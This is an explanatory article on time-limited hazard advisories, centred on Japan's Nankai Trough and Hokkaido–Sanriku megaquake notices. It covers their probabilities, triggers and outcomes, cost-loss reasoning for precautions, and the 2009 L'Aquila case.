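# Temporary Advisories of Elevated but Uncertain Hazard: Design, Duration and Public Response

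## What is a temporary hazard advisory?

A temporary hazard advisory is a time-limited public notice that a serious event has become more likely than usual but is still unlikely. Governments issue these advisories about earthquakes, volcanic unrest, terrorism and severe weather.

Japan issued a temporary hazard advisory on 20 April 2026, after a magnitude 7.7 earthquake struck off Sanriku, the Pacific coast of northern Honshu, at 16:52. At 19:30 the Cabinet Office and the Japan Meteorological Agency (JMA) announced that a much larger earthquake might follow. They put the chance of an earthquake of about magnitude 8 or more in the next week at roughly 1%, against roughly 0.1% in normal times (Cabinet Office and JMA, 2026, *北海道・三陸沖後発地震注意情報について*). They asked people in 182 municipalities to be ready to flee at any moment and otherwise to carry on as normal. No such earthquake came, and the special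 call for caution ended at 17:00 on 27 April.

### One per cent against a tenth of one per cent

The 0.1% is the base rate, the probability of the event in an ordinary period of the same length. The length matters because an earthquake that is very likely within decades can still be very unlikely in a given week. The Cabinet Office and JMA took their base rate from seismologists' long-term estimate that a magnitude 8 class earthquake has about a 90% chance of happening within thirty years in the sea off Nemuro, in eastern Hokkaido. Spreading the 90% evenly over the roughly 1,565 weeks in thirty years gives 0.06% a week, while a constant weekly chance that compounds to 90% over the whole period is 0.15%.

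The 1% has a different origin. Between 1904 and 2021 the world had 1,529 earthquakes of magnitude 7.0 or more, and in 19 of those cases one of magnitude 7.8 or more followed within seven days and 500 kilometres. That is 1.2%. (Nineteen is a small number, and a true rate anywhere from about 0.7% to 1.9% would fit it.)

The probability gain, which is the current probability divided by the base rate, is about ten here. This figure is rough because the current probability comes from worldwide data and the base rate from one stretch of sea floor, and the unrounded figures allow anything from about 8 to about 22. A gain of that size means that something has changed, but the event can still be unlikely, so readers also need the absolute probability. On average, a thousand ordinary weeks would include one great earthquake. A thousand weeks that each follow a magnitude 7 shock would include ten, one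 of which would have happened anyway, and the other 990 weeks would pass without a great earthquake.

A probability gain can mislead when it is quoted without the base rate. Japan issued its first notice of this kind in August 2024, for the Nankai Trough, an undersea fault zone off the country's southern coast. *Why Japan issued its first-ever mega-earthquake alert* (Ogasa, 2024) reports that the seismologist Naoshi Hirata put the chance of a megaquake that week at one in several hundred, and the chance over thirty years at 70 to 80%. Those figures imply a weekly base rate of just under 0.1% and a gain of perhaps two to four. The article also describes a study which found that, if a megaquake had already struck the same fault, the chance of another within a week would be between 2.1% and 77%, or 100 to 3,600 times normal. Both ends of that range imply a weekly base rate near 0.02%, about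 a fifth of the rate implied by the thirty-year estimate. Two groups of experts can therefore agree on the probability for the coming week and still report gains that differ fivefold, because they use different base rates.

The absolute probability also needs careful interpretation, because it depends on what counts as the event. Ogasa noted that, according to the US Geological Survey, an earthquake has on average a 5% chance of being followed within a week by a larger one nearby. That is five times the Japanese figure but far less alarming, because the second earthquake may only be larger than a tremor that hardly anyone noticed.

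In April the JMA's headline statement was that the likelihood of a huge earthquake was "relatively higher than during normal times", as quoted in AFP's *Japan warns of 'huge' earthquake after powerful tremor* (2026). The one-in-a-hundred figure came further down, so anyone who read only the headline statement learned that the risk had risen, but not by how much or to what level.

### Other notices that look similar

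People on the coast of Iwate, in the north-east, received several official messages within three hours that day, but only one was an advisory in the sense used here.

The advisory was not a prediction, which would claim that an event of a given size will happen at a given time and place. The Cabinet Office and JMA wrote that they were not announcing that a large earthquake would certainly occur in any given period. They added that the government never announces a date for a coming earthquake, so any message that gives one is false.

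A warning is a notice that a harmful event is under way, imminent or probable. Iwate also had a tsunami warning, at 17:08, which told people near the shore and along rivers to get to high ground at once. It is included in the papers of the prefecture's emergency meeting that evening, Iwate prefecture's *第１回 災害対策本部員会議* (2026). The Japan Meteorological Agency uses different channels for warnings. Its brochure *Earthquakes and Tsunamis* describes how information that calls for urgent evasive action goes straight to residents by mobile phone, television and the emergency broadcast system, while the agency passes other information to governments and the media and posts it on its website.

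An evacuation order directs people to leave a place. Kent and Asada (2026) reported in *Tsunami advisory lifted after Japan earthquake but warnings issued* that authorities issued such orders to more than 180,000 people because of the tsunami. The megaquake notice did not order anyone to leave. The next day, the city of Ishinomaki told residents in *市民の皆様へのお願い* (2026) that they did not need to evacuate now and should live normally for about a week while checking their preparations. An advisory can include advice to leave, though. Under the highest level of the Nankai Trough system, described in the Cabinet Office and Japan Meteorological Agency's *Nankai Trough Earthquake* (2025), people who could not outrun a tsunami evacuate for a week after an earthquake of magnitude 8 or more on the plate boundary, in case a second great earthquake follows.

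Permanent safety advice, such as bolting the wardrobe to the wall, storing water and knowing the way uphill, applies all year, and the April notice repeated much of it. Unlike a temporary advisory, it is also meant for times when the probability of an earthquake is at its base rate, which is not zero. After an earthquake in Aichi prefecture injured 24 people on 8 November 2026, a JMA panel found no sign that a Nankai Trough megaquake had become more likely. News On Japan's *Major Earthquake Could Strike Japan at Any Time* reported that Hirata, who chairs the panel, added that this did not mean one would not happen.

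The advisory most closely resembles the routine caution that the JMA gives after any strong earthquake. When a magnitude 7.1 earthquake hit Kumamoto on 28 July 2026, the agency urged people to watch for shaking of up to the top level of the Japanese intensity scale for about a week (Kudo, 2026, *熊本県で震度7、気象庁「今後2～3日は最大震度7程度に注意」 熊本地震から10年...関係は*). It gave a similar caution for Iwate on 20 April. Both the caution and the advisory are temporary and concern a raised hazard. But the caution covers more shaking of about the strength just felt, whereas the advisory covers a rare, many times larger earthquake whose tsunami could reach coasts that the first earthquake barely shook.

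What an authority claims about probability, and what it asks people to do, are better guides to whether a notice is an advisory than its label. In American tornado forecasting, a "watch" means that conditions favour tornadoes and a "warning" means that someone has seen one or radar indicates one, so the watch is closer to an advisory as defined here. The JMA grades tsunami notices by expected wave height, issuing a "warning" for waves of up to three metres and an "advisory" for waves of up to one metre. Even under the advisory, Kent and Asada explained, people should leave the coast immediately. English-speaking residents therefore encountered the word "advisory" twice on 20 April, once for a wave already on its way and once for a 1% chance. Journalists add to the confusion. *Earthquake Advisory* (2026), on the website Nippon.com, called the same notice an advisory in one sentence and a warning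 in the next.

### The five parts of an advisory

Every advisory needs five parts: a trigger, a statement of likelihood, an audience, a recommended action and an ending.

The trigger is the observation or rule that causes an authority to consider or issue the notice. In April the trigger was an earthquake of magnitude 7.0 or more in or near the zone where planners expect a great earthquake. (The agency used moment magnitude, which is based on how far the fault slipped. The Sanriku earthquake measured 7.4 on this scale rather than 7.7.) If officials publish the trigger in advance, outsiders can check whether they followed it, and officials do not have to debate whether to issue a notice during the event.

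The advisory gave a one in a hundred chance of an earthquake of magnitude 8 class or above within seven days. A statement of likelihood has to include the probability, the size of the event and the period. People who hear only that "the risk is higher" will supply their own number, because the phrase could mean 1% or 50%.

The advisory was addressed to everyone in 182 cities, towns and villages in seven prefectures from Hokkaido to Chiba. According to the Cabinet Office and Japan Meteorological Agency's leaflet on the system, *Megaquakes along the Japan and Chishima Trenches* (2025), the area includes places that could expect very strong shaking or a tsunami of three metres or more. It therefore depends on where the feared earthquake would do harm, which may not be where people felt the recent earthquake.

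Officials asked everyone in the area to recheck ordinary preparations, such as escape routes, food stocks and ways of reaching family. For the week itself, they also asked them to be ready to leave at once, day or night, and to keep an emergency bag within reach. They asked businesses to stay open and to review how they would lead staff and customers out.

The advisory ended at a set time, the first full hour after 168 hours had passed since the earthquake. According to the leaflet, it lasts a week because people can keep responding for only so long. The danger continues after that. Jiji Press' *Quake Advisory Lifted 1 Week after Major Temblor off Northeastern Japan* (2026) reported that residents should still prepare for a megaquake after 5 p.m. on the Monday. From then on, though, they were back to permanent advice. If an authority never ends an advisory, it becomes permanent advice, and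 the authority can no longer use it to tell people that this week is different.

### Four outcomes

An authority either issues an advisory or does not, and the event either happens in the period or does not.

| | The event happens | The event does not happen |
|---|---|---|
| **Advisory in force** | Forewarned event: people have had time to take precautions | Quiet outcome: the precautions turn out to have been unnecessary |
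| **No advisory** | Miss: the event finds people with only their everyday preparations | An ordinary period |

A quiet outcome occurs when an advisory period ends without the event. Japan's notices of August 2024, December 2025 and April 2026 all ended that way. A miss is an event that occurs when no advisory is in force. The magnitude 9.0 Tohoku earthquake of March 2011 was a miss. A magnitude 7.3 shock had struck the same waters two days before, but Japan did not yet have a system for telling anyone what that might mean.

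An advisory system can follow its own rule perfectly and still miss an earthquake. The Cabinet Office and JMA point out that earthquakes of magnitude 8 and above often strike suddenly, with no advisory in force. This kind of trigger relies on a smaller earthquake coming first, so when none does, the system issues no advisory.

Quiet outcomes are harder to judge fairly, because one quiet week is only weak evidence that an advisory was wrong. Officials who gave a 1% chance of a great earthquake also gave a 99% chance that none would happen. Suppose someone thinks the true chance in such weeks is equally likely to be 1% or still 0.1%, and that the advisory was pointless if it is 0.1%. A quiet week has a probability of 99% in the first case and 99.9% in the second, so this person should respond to such a week by lowering their confidence in the 1% figure only from 50% to 49.8%. If the 1% figure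 is right, even a hundred advisories in a row have a better than one in three chance of all ending quietly, and it would take about 300 before an unbroken run became really suspicious. A single great earthquake during an advisory would be much stronger evidence, moving the same person from even odds to about ten to one in favour of the 1% figure.

Quiet weeks cannot refute the officials' 1% figure, but they cannot do much to confirm it either, and Japan's own advisories will not settle whether it is right in anyone's lifetime. The figure is based on the 1,529 earthquakes in the world catalogue, so critics who doubt it should examine that evidence, for instance by asking whether a worldwide average suits this particular trench.

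A temporary hazard advisory is different from a mistaken warning. On 16 October 2026 the JMA sent an earthquake early warning, the alarm that tells people to expect strong shaking within seconds, to areas from Hokkaido to central Japan. Its system had located an earthquake in the Kuril Islands and overestimated its magnitude at 9.9, as the agency explained in *令和８年10月16日12時40分に発表した緊急地震速報（警報）について* (2026). The agency cancelled the warning eight minutes later, and no strong shaking occurred in Japan, according to J-CAST News's *「千島列島でM9.9」緊急地震速報が出された背景 8分後に取り消し...まさかサイバー攻撃* (2026). The agency's claim that strong shaking was coming was false when it was made. The claim in April was about a probability, and nothing in the following week showed it to be false.

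### Enough response, and not too much

When no disaster follows an advisory, people have taken precautions they turned out not to need. Officials ask for those precautions because the possible loss is so large. In the government's worst case, a magnitude 9 class earthquake off northern Japan kills about 199,000 people, and the Cabinet Office and Japan Meteorological Agency estimate that preparation, including a readier public, could cut the damage by about 80%. But the first notice, in August 2024, led to panic-buying of rice and cancelled hotel bookings, according to AFP. In April officials asked the public not to hoard.

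The main difficulty for an authority is getting people to take precautions that would help if the event comes but are bearable if it does not. If a whole coast closed its schools and slept on the hills as though the earthquake were certain, it would do so for nothing about 99 times for every time it was right. If everyone ignored the advisory, it would be useless in the one week that mattered. The precautions therefore have to be ones that people can take a hundred times to be ready for one earthquake, and will still be willing to take after many advisories that end in nothing. Authorities cannot assume that willingness. The head of the disaster bureau in Rikuzentakata, a city that the 2011 tsunami devastated, expects people to get used to such advisories. He told the local newspaper that he is watching whether they form a habit of checking their preparations each time or of deciding that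 it is safe to do nothing (菅野, 2026, *認知度は58％まで向上 北海道・三陸沖後発地震注意情報 市がアンケート結果公表*).

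## How do Japan's megaquake advisories work?

Japan has two advisory systems for great earthquakes. One covers the Nankai Trough in the south-west, and the other covers the Japan and Chishima trenches off northern Honshu and Hokkaido. In both, officials follow a rule they published in advance, which requires them to issue a notice within about three hours of an earthquake of roughly magnitude 7 in the area covered. The requirement applies whether or not seismologists find the earthquake worrying, and some seismologists objected when officials first applied the rule.

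### The Nankai Trough

The JMA introduced a provisional version of the Nankai Trough Earthquake Extra Information in 2017 and the current one in 2019, according to The Japan Times. The fault has ruptured in two stages before. In 1854 the western side ruptured about 32 hours after the eastern side, and in the 1940s the gap was about two years. When one side ruptures, people along the other have reason to fear a second earthquake soon.

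Toda, Stein and Sevilgen (2024), in *Japan’s magnitude 7.1 shock triggers megaquake warning*, trace the magnitude 7 rule instead to the 2011 Tohoku earthquake, which was far larger than the government had thought possible there. The government then raised its estimate of the largest Nankai earthquake from magnitude 8.6 to 9.1 and extended the area that such an earthquake might rupture as far as Miyazaki, on the island of Kyushu. It also decided that any shock of magnitude 7.0 or more inside that area would lead to a notice.

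The Cabinet Office and Japan Meteorological Agency set out the procedure in their leaflet. It begins when an earthquake of magnitude 6.8 or more strikes in or around the area. It can also begin with a possible slow slip, in which the plates creep past each other without any movement that residents would notice. Five to thirty minutes later the agency announces that it is analysing the event. The Nankai Trough Earthquake Assessment Committee, the expert panel that Hirata chairs, advises it on the data, and after about two hours the agency announces a result. (The analysis presumably starts at 6.8 rather than 7.0 because first estimates of magnitude can be too low.)

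If the event does not meet the criteria, the agency announces "analysis complete" and asks for nothing beyond ordinary preparation. Otherwise it issues one of two notices, the Megathrust Earthquake Alert or the less serious Megathrust Earthquake Attention, which English-language media usually call a megaquake advisory. The table compares them with the single notice in the northern system.

| Notice | Trigger | What officials ask of residents | Duration |
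|---|---|---|---|
| Nankai: Megathrust Earthquake Alert | Magnitude 8.0 or more on the plate boundary | Recheck preparations; leave for a week if there would be no time to escape a tsunami | One week, then a second week at the lower level |
| Nankai: Megathrust Earthquake Attention | Magnitude 7.0 to 7.9 on the plate boundary; 7.0 or more elsewhere in the area or up to about 50 km beyond the trench; or a clear slow slip | Recheck preparations | One week; for a slow slip, until experts judge that it has ended |
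| Northern advisory | Moment magnitude 7.0 or more in the expected source area, or close enough to affect it | Recheck preparations; stay ready to leave at once | One week |

The call to leave for a week matters on this coast because the fault is so close to land. Toda and colleagues estimate that people there might have about five minutes' notice of a tsunami, compared with 17 minutes in 2011. Japan has not yet used this highest level.

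### The northern trenches

The northern system, the Off the Coast of Hokkaido and Sanriku Subsequent Earthquake Advisory, began in December 2022. An earthquake qualifies if it has a moment magnitude (Mw) of at least 7.0 and strikes in the area where planners expect a great earthquake, which runs from the sea off Nemuro to the sea off Iwate. An earthquake outside the area also qualifies if it is close enough for its size. To check this, the JMA estimates the length L, in kilometres, of the fault that broke:

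log₁₀ L = 0.5 × Mw − 1.85

An earthquake counts if L is greater than the shortest distance from its epicentre to the area. The formula gives an L of about 45 km for Mw 7.0, 71 km for Mw 7.4 and 141 km for Mw 8.0. A magnitude 8-class first earthquake off Miyagi or Fukushima, south of the area, could therefore lead to an advisory, as the Cabinet Office explained before the launch.

The November 2022 design report by the Cabinet Office and JMA leaves the decision to JMA, which needs little deliberation to make it. JMA staff calculate the earthquake's moment magnitude, which takes longer than the first published magnitude, and compare it with the criteria. If the earthquake qualifies, JMA and the Cabinet Office hold a joint press conference, where JMA explains the hazard and the Cabinet Office tells people what to do. This process took two hours and 45 minutes in December 2025 and two hours and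 38 minutes in April 2026. Either would have been quick enough to warn people in 1963, when an Mw 8.5 earthquake struck off the island of Iturup 18 hours after one of Mw 7.0.

Ishinomaki City has explained to its residents that advice under the Nankai system varies with the situation, while the northern advice is always the same. This holds even when the probability is ten times higher. After a first earthquake of Mw 8.0 or more, the design report puts the chance of another magnitude 8 class earthquake within a week at about 10%, yet it still rules out evacuation in advance. Hirata gives about the same probability for a second great earthquake in the Nankai Trough, where the government would ask some people to leave home for a week.

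The design report justifies the difference partly by history, because there is no known case of the northern trenches breaking one half at a time as the Nankai Trough does, and also cites the economic loss from evacuating. The historical argument is hard to reconcile with the report's own figure. If the chance really is one in ten after a northern magnitude 8, people who could not outrun the tsunami face much the same danger on either coast. A better argument may be that these people are always in danger, since most great earthquakes come without a smaller one first. The report says that their communities should build evacuation towers and escape routes, or move buildings, rather than rely on an advisory.

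English-language newspapers called the notice a megaquake advisory, but the panel that wrote the report had left the word for "giant" out of the name. It thought that such a name alone might make people overreact to an unlikely event. It chose "subsequent earthquake" partly to distinguish the notice from the Nankai Alert, which includes a call to evacuate.

The panel expected about one advisory every two years, based on past earthquakes. None came in the first three years, and then two came within five months, so the total by April 2026 was close to the prediction. If one advisory in a hundred is followed by a great earthquake, that would happen about once every two centuries at the expected rate. Knowing this, the panel urged the public to regard an advisory with no great earthquake after it as a practice swing rather than a swing and a miss.

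### Where the probabilities come from

The Nankai system's probabilities come from the same kind of worldwide count as the 1% figure in the northern system. Both use counts because no instrument can measure how close a particular fault is to breaking.

In the northern count, 16 of the 1,529 earthquakes were followed by a great earthquake within three days, 19 (1.2%) within seven and 27 within thirty, according to the Cabinet Office and JMA. Most of the extra danger in the first week therefore comes in the first three days. The edition of the catalogue makes little difference to the seven-day rate. The December 2025 announcement used an older edition, which ended in 2017 and had 17 cases among 1,477 earthquakes, also 1.2%.

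The 1% is the chance of an earthquake of Mw 7.8 or more, whereas the worst case that officials describe is a magnitude 9 class earthquake. The design report says that the largest earthquakes are even less likely, but gives no number. As a rule, earthquakes become about ten times rarer with each additional unit of magnitude. If this holds for such large earthquakes, the chance of a magnitude 9 in the week would be nearer one in a thousand than one in a hundred.

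The count also includes first earthquakes of magnitude 8 and above, about one in ten of which are followed by another great earthquake, but officials quote the rate for all sizes combined after a magnitude 7. The world has roughly one earthquake of magnitude 8 or more a year, so about a hundred of the 1,529 were probably that large, and they would account for around ten of the 19 cases. That would leave nine cases among some 1,400 smaller earthquakes, or about 0.6%. This calculation is rough and relies on small numbers, but it suggests that 1% was somewhat high for the December and April advisories, which both followed Mw 7.4 earthquakes.

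For the Nankai Trough, Hirata's figure in August 2024 was once in several hundred cases. Manabu Hashimoto, a former director of Kyoto University's Disaster Prevention Research Institute, put the chance at 0.5 to 0.6% for the week, The Japan Times reported. The gap between these figures and the northern 1% does not show that the north is two or more times as dangerous after a magnitude 7, because the rate depends on the rules of the count. The northern researchers counted any successor within 500 km, and a smaller radius or a higher minimum magnitude would leave fewer cases in the same catalogue. Using one definition for both systems would help the public, who could now reasonably think that experts regard a magnitude 7 off Iwate as much more ominous than one off Miyazaki.

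### The three advisories

The first advisory followed an earthquake off Miyazaki at 16:42 on 8 August 2024. The JMA gave it a magnitude of 7.1 and a moment magnitude of 7.0, the minimum for an advisory. The earthquake did limited damage, and Toda and colleagues mention a half-metre tsunami and no reported deaths. That evening the agency issued the Megathrust Earthquake Attention for 707 municipalities, in a belt from the Tokyo region to Kyushu. The Japan Times described initial confusion about whether officials were forecasting a megaquake. No megaquake occurred before the advisory ended on 15 August.

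The northern system's first advisory came sixteen months later, after a magnitude 7.5 earthquake struck off Aomori at 23:15 on 8 December 2025. Shaking reached upper 6, the second-highest level on the Japanese scale, in the city of Hachinohe, and tsunamis of up to 70 cm reached the coast, as Jiji Press reported in *Japanese Public Urged to Stay Vigilant after Quake Advisory Ends*. The agency issued the advisory for 182 municipalities at 02:00 the next morning. Many people there had a more urgent concern, a tsunami warning that was in force until 02:45, according to the Headquarters for Earthquake Research Promotion's *Earthquake Offshore East of Aomori Prefecture on December 8*. The system's designers had foreseen this overlap, and their draft announcement tells people under a tsunami warning to stay somewhere safe until it ends, and only then to prepare for a possible second earthquake.

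The December advisory ended at 12 a.m. on 16 December. Officials said the probability of a megaquake had decreased somewhat, according to The Independent's *Japan lifts megaquake advisory but urges public to remain vigilant*.

The third advisory came on 20 April 2026, again during a tsunami warning. The largest wave measured 0.8 m, at Kuji in Iwate, according to the Headquarters for Earthquake Research Promotion's *Earthquake Offshore of Sanriku on April 20*. The advisory covered the same 182 municipalities as in December, although the earthquake that triggered it struck in a different place. Officials had drawn up the list from models of the great earthquake they fear, and it does not change with the triggering earthquake. A fixed list makes the advisory quick to issue and easy to rehearse, but less precise. The JMA says the probability of another large earthquake falls with distance from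 the first, yet people in Chiba, hundreds of kilometres to the south, received the same notice as people in Aomori.

### Earthquakes that did not qualify

Several large earthquakes in the same waters did not lead to a megaquake advisory. One of magnitude 6.9 struck off Sanriku on 9 November 2025, five days into a burst of activity that the Japan Meteorological Agency (2026) described. Another, of magnitude 6.7, struck on 12 December, during the first northern advisory and near the earthquake that had triggered it. The agency issued tsunami advisories for four prefectures, according to Jiji Press' *New Quake Triggers Tsunami Advisories for Japan's Hokkaido, Aomori* (2025). The earthquake did not meet the criteria for a new megaquake advisory, which would have restarted the week from that morning, so the existing one ended on its original date.

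The hardest case to explain to the public came on 25 June 2026, when the Japan Meteorological Agency issued no advisory after an earthquake off Iwate. The earthquake struck at 07:30 and shook the town of Hashikami at upper 6, compared with a maximum of upper 5 in April. It and a smaller earthquake three days later injured 17 people, according to the agency's *2026年６月25日 岩手県沖の地震* (2026). The agency first put the magnitude at 6.9. At 10:15 it raised the magnitude to 7.2 and announced its decision not to issue an advisory.

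The June earthquake did not trigger an advisory because its moment magnitude was only 6.8, according to the agency's *令和８年６月25日07時30分頃の岩手県沖の地震に伴う北海道・三陸沖後発地震注意情報に係る調査結果について* (2026). This would have baffled anyone who had learned that the threshold was magnitude 7, because the first published magnitude is a different measure, based on the height of the seismic waves. Moment magnitude measures how much of the fault slipped and how far. By that measure, the June earthquake was about half the size of one at the threshold and an eighth the size of April's. It felt stronger on land, but how strongly people feel an earthquake depends a good deal on how near and how deep it is.

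The agency applied its rule correctly in June, but the chance of a great earthquake would still have been above its base rate, because the probability does not jump at Mw 7.0. In standard aftershock statistics, the number of follow-up earthquakes grows about tenfold with each unit of the first earthquake's magnitude, so June's earthquake would have raised the chance by perhaps a quarter as much as April's. Any threshold will produce cases like this. Announcing the negative result and the measurement behind it was useful because people who had just been through severe shaking could otherwise have wondered whether officials had overlooked them.

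### Did the 2024 earthquake bring a megaquake closer?

Toda and colleagues thought the August 2024 earthquake had struck in the wrong place to justify an advisory. They pointed out that earthquakes of about magnitude 7 recur every 25 to 30 years in the Hyuga-nada, the sea off Miyazaki. Earlier ones struck in 1931, 1961 and 1996, and their rupture areas overlapped. The plates there move about 1.3 m past each other in 30 years, roughly as far as the fault slipped in 2024. These moderate earthquakes may therefore release all the strain that builds up, leaving little for a great one. The 1,400-year record of great Nankai earthquakes also includes none that broke the fault as far as the 2024 site, although the ruptures of 684, 1361 and 1707 may have entered the Hyuga-nada.

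They also calculated that the 2024 earthquake had added 0.01 bar of stress to the part of the fault that broke in 1946, about a tenth of the increase usually associated with more earthquakes. At the nearest likely edge of earlier great ruptures, they found an increase of about 0.1 bar, which they called small but not insignificant. Small earthquakes had not become more frequent on the 1946 section. They concluded that a megaquake in the following days or months was highly unlikely, though not impossible.

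Of these arguments, the stress calculation gives the best reason to think that the true probability was below the worldwide average. It addresses the question behind the advisory, which was whether an earthquake in the Hyuga-nada could set off the neighbouring section, which has had 80 years to build up strain. The point about strain is weaker because it mainly concerns whether a great rupture could spread into the Hyuga-nada. The fact that earlier Hyuga-nada earthquakes passed without a megaquake is almost no evidence against the official figure. Toda and colleagues list six earlier shocks of about magnitude 7 in the area and just to the north of it. If each had carried a 1% chance of a great earthquake within a week, there would still have been a 94% chance that none followed.

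On the other side, in 2016 Hyodo and colleagues simulated a magnitude 7 earthquake in the Hyuga-nada and concluded that it could bring forward the next Nankai earthquake, so disaster planning should allow for this. Toda and colleagues replied that the model better matched a magnitude 7.5 earthquake in 1968, which was larger and closer to the old ruptures, but they still suspect that the study influenced the government.

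Other critics object to the system as a whole. Hashimoto thinks a chance of about half a per cent does not justify the disruption, and that people should be ready at all times. Takeshi Sagiya of Nagoya University argues that the official 70 to 80% chance of a great Nankai earthquake within thirty years relies on speculative models, and that without them it could be 30% or less. He may be right, but this weakens the case for an advisory less than it seems to, because the probability for the week after a magnitude 7 earthquake comes from the world catalogue and would not change. A lower base rate would therefore make the probability gain larger.

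Toda and colleagues want advisories to depend more on where the earthquake strikes. They would have supported an advisory, or even a stronger alert, if the same earthquake had struck the section that broke in 1944 and 1946. But the agency has only about two hours to decide, and seismologists had not settled the Hyuga-nada question in the eight years since Hyodo and colleagues published their model. A panel that judged each case on its merits would often have to choose between rival models at short notice.

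Relying on local evidence might also have led to the wrong choice in the case that matters most. Before March 2011, the government expected nothing above magnitude 8.6 in the Japan Trench. Experts who judged the magnitude 7.3 foreshock by the local record, as Toda and colleagues judge the 2024 earthquake, would have had little reason to expect a magnitude 9.0 two days later. A uniform rule protects people against that kind of mistake, but it also produces some advisories that local evidence does not support.

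The agency could keep the uniform trigger and still use local knowledge. It could issue the notice automatically, give the worldwide figure, and explain why some experts think the chance is lower in this case. In August 2024, this would have added one paragraph about the Hyuga-nada to the notice.

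## When is a small rise in probability worth announcing?

Announcing that a great earthquake has become more likely is useful only if some of the people who hear it should now do something that was not worth doing the week before. The cost-loss rule is a way to work this out.

### The cost-loss rule

Suppose an event has probability p in the coming week. A precaution costs C and would prevent a loss of L if the event came. People who take the precaution pay C whatever happens. People who do not take it pay nothing in a quiet week and lose L if the event comes, so on average they lose p × L. The precaution is therefore worth taking when

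C < p × L

or, equivalently, when p is greater than C/L. A precaution that costs a hundredth of the loss it would prevent is worth taking if the chance of the event is above 1%. Douglas and Azarbakht (2020), in *Cost–benefit analyses to assess the potential of Operational Earthquake Forecasting*, write the same rule as a ratio, R = pL/C, and look for precautions with an R above 1.

L includes only the loss that the precaution would prevent. Evacuating a town before an earthquake saves the residents but not their houses, so the houses do not count towards L for an evacuation. C must include lost wages and trade as well as money spent.

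The rule also assumes that people care only about averages. Most do not, which is why they buy insurance that costs more than the average loss it covers. Someone who is similarly cautious about earthquakes could reasonably take precautions at a probability somewhat below C/L.

### A worked example with invented numbers

All the numbers in this example are invented. A resident of a low-lying coast has a 10% risk of death if a great earthquake strikes. Staying ready to evacuate for a week, with a packed bag by the door and someone always listening for the alarm, halves the risk but takes effort and lost sleep equivalent to 30,000 yen. Leaving the coast for the week removes the risk and costs 200,000 yen. The resident values a life at 300 million yen.

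If the earthquake happens, readiness prevents an average loss of 15 million yen (5% of 300 million), and evacuation prevents 30 million. Each precaution is worth the loss it prevents multiplied by the chance of the earthquake that week.

| Chance of the earthquake this week | Readiness is worth (costs 30,000 yen) | Evacuation is worth (costs 200,000 yen) | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 15,000 yen | 30,000 yen | Neither |
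| 1 in 300 | 50,000 yen | 100,000 yen | Readiness |
| 1% | 150,000 yen | 300,000 yen | Readiness |
| 10% | 1,500,000 yen | 3,000,000 yen | Evacuation |

When the probability of the hazard is 1 in 300, an advisory can justify preparing but not evacuating, because only preparing has benefits that outweigh the expense and disruption.

At 1%, both precautions satisfy the rule, but readiness is the better choice. It leaves the resident 120,000 yen better off on average, compared with 100,000 yen for evacuation. Evacuating instead of getting ready costs 170,000 yen more and prevents only 150,000 yen more in average loss. The rule compares a precaution with doing nothing, so people with several options need to apply it again to each extra step. Here the resident should get ready once the chance is above 0.2% and leave once it is above about 1.1%.

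These thresholds depend on the person. If the resident could not climb the hill quickly and so faced a 40% risk of death, leaving would already be the best choice at 1 in 300. A neighbour whose house stands above the reach of any possible tsunami would not need to leave for one, however likely it was.

On these numbers, Japan's northern advisory, which calls for readiness but not evacuation at a 1% chance, is right for someone with a 10% risk. The same advice would be wrong after a magnitude 8 earthquake, when the chance is about 10%. Hashimoto's objection that half a per cent does not justify the disruption would hold for evacuation but not for readiness.

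### Which precautions need an advisory?

In an ordinary week, with a 0.1% chance of the earthquake, readiness is worth 15,000 yen and costs 30,000. A household that kept it up all year would spend about 1.6 million yen on protection worth half as much. In a week with a 1% chance, the same readiness is worth five times its cost. An advisory is useful for precautions like this one, which are worth their cost at the current probability but not at the base rate. If a precaution is worth its cost even at the base rate, people should take it all the time, as Douglas and Azarbakht point out. If it is not worth its cost at the current probability, they should not take it even during the advisory.

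When the chance rises from 0.1% to 1%, the precautions that an advisory can justify are therefore those that cost between a thousandth and a hundredth of the loss they would prevent. Douglas and Azarbakht give some rough American prices for small jobs. Roping a set of gas cylinders takes $20 of work and prevents an average loss of $10,000, because they assume a one in a hundred chance that a falling cylinder starts a million-dollar fire. That gives a threshold of 0.2%. Moving a sculpture out of danger costs $50 and saves a $50,000 repair, for a threshold of 0.1%. Taking a hundred boxes down from high shelves costs $200 and saves goods worth $10,000, so the threshold is 2%. (They give the ratio of loss to cost for the boxes as 20, but their own figures make it 50.)

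Some of these jobs, such as roping the cylinders, are worth doing without an advisory because the protection lasts beyond the week. If the weekly chance of shaking strong enough to topple the cylinders were 0.1%, the rope would save $10 a week on average and pay for itself in two weeks. Advisories are most useful for precautions that burden people for as long as they continue, such as sleeping in their clothes, keeping extra staff on call or staying away from the shore.

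### L'Aquila: the cost of reassurance

In 2009 officials in the Italian city of L'Aquila faced a small rise in the probability of a large earthquake and had no established way of announcing it. Small earthquakes had become more frequent there in January, and local authorities evacuated schools. A laboratory technician, Gioacchino Giuliani, then began to predict earthquakes from measurements of radon gas. According to Jordan (2013), *Lessons of L'Aquila for Operational Earthquake Forecasting*, at least two of Giuliani's predictions were false alarms, but the media reported them widely and some people left their towns. Government scientists replied that there was no valid way to predict earthquakes, that swarms of small ones were common in the area, and that a larger one remained improbable. People continued to worry even though these statements were true.

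A magnitude 4.1 earthquake struck on 30 March, and the next day Italy's Department of Civil Protection brought its expert panel, the Major Risk Commission, to L'Aquila. In a telephone call that investigators recorded before the meeting, the department's head, Guido Bertolaso, told a local official that "we want to reassure the public". He said the experts would explain that a hundred magnitude 4 tremors were better than silence because they released energy, so a damaging one would never happen.

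The commission concluded only that a series of small earthquakes was not a sure predictor of a strong one. But Bernardo De Bernardinis, the department's deputy head, had told a press conference before the meeting that, according to scientists, "there is no danger, because there is an ongoing discharge of energy".

That was false. Each additional unit of magnitude represents about 32 times as much energy, so it would take some 2,800 tremors of magnitude 4 to release as much as one earthquake of magnitude 6.3. Small earthquakes also make a large one more likely in the short term. Jordan estimates that the swarm had raised the probability of a large earthquake perhaps as much as a hundredfold. The probability was still low, and an alarm that week would have been over a hundred times more likely to be false than true.

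Shortly before 11 p.m. on 5 April, a magnitude 3.9 earthquake shook the city. People in the region usually spend the night outdoors after such a shock, and Vincenzo Vittorini discussed doing so with his wife and their frightened nine-year-old daughter. He remembered official statements that each tremor made a big earthquake less likely, and persuaded them to stay in. The magnitude 6.3 earthquake struck at 3:32 a.m. and killed 309 people. Seven of them, including Vittorini's wife and daughter, died when the family's apartment building collapsed.

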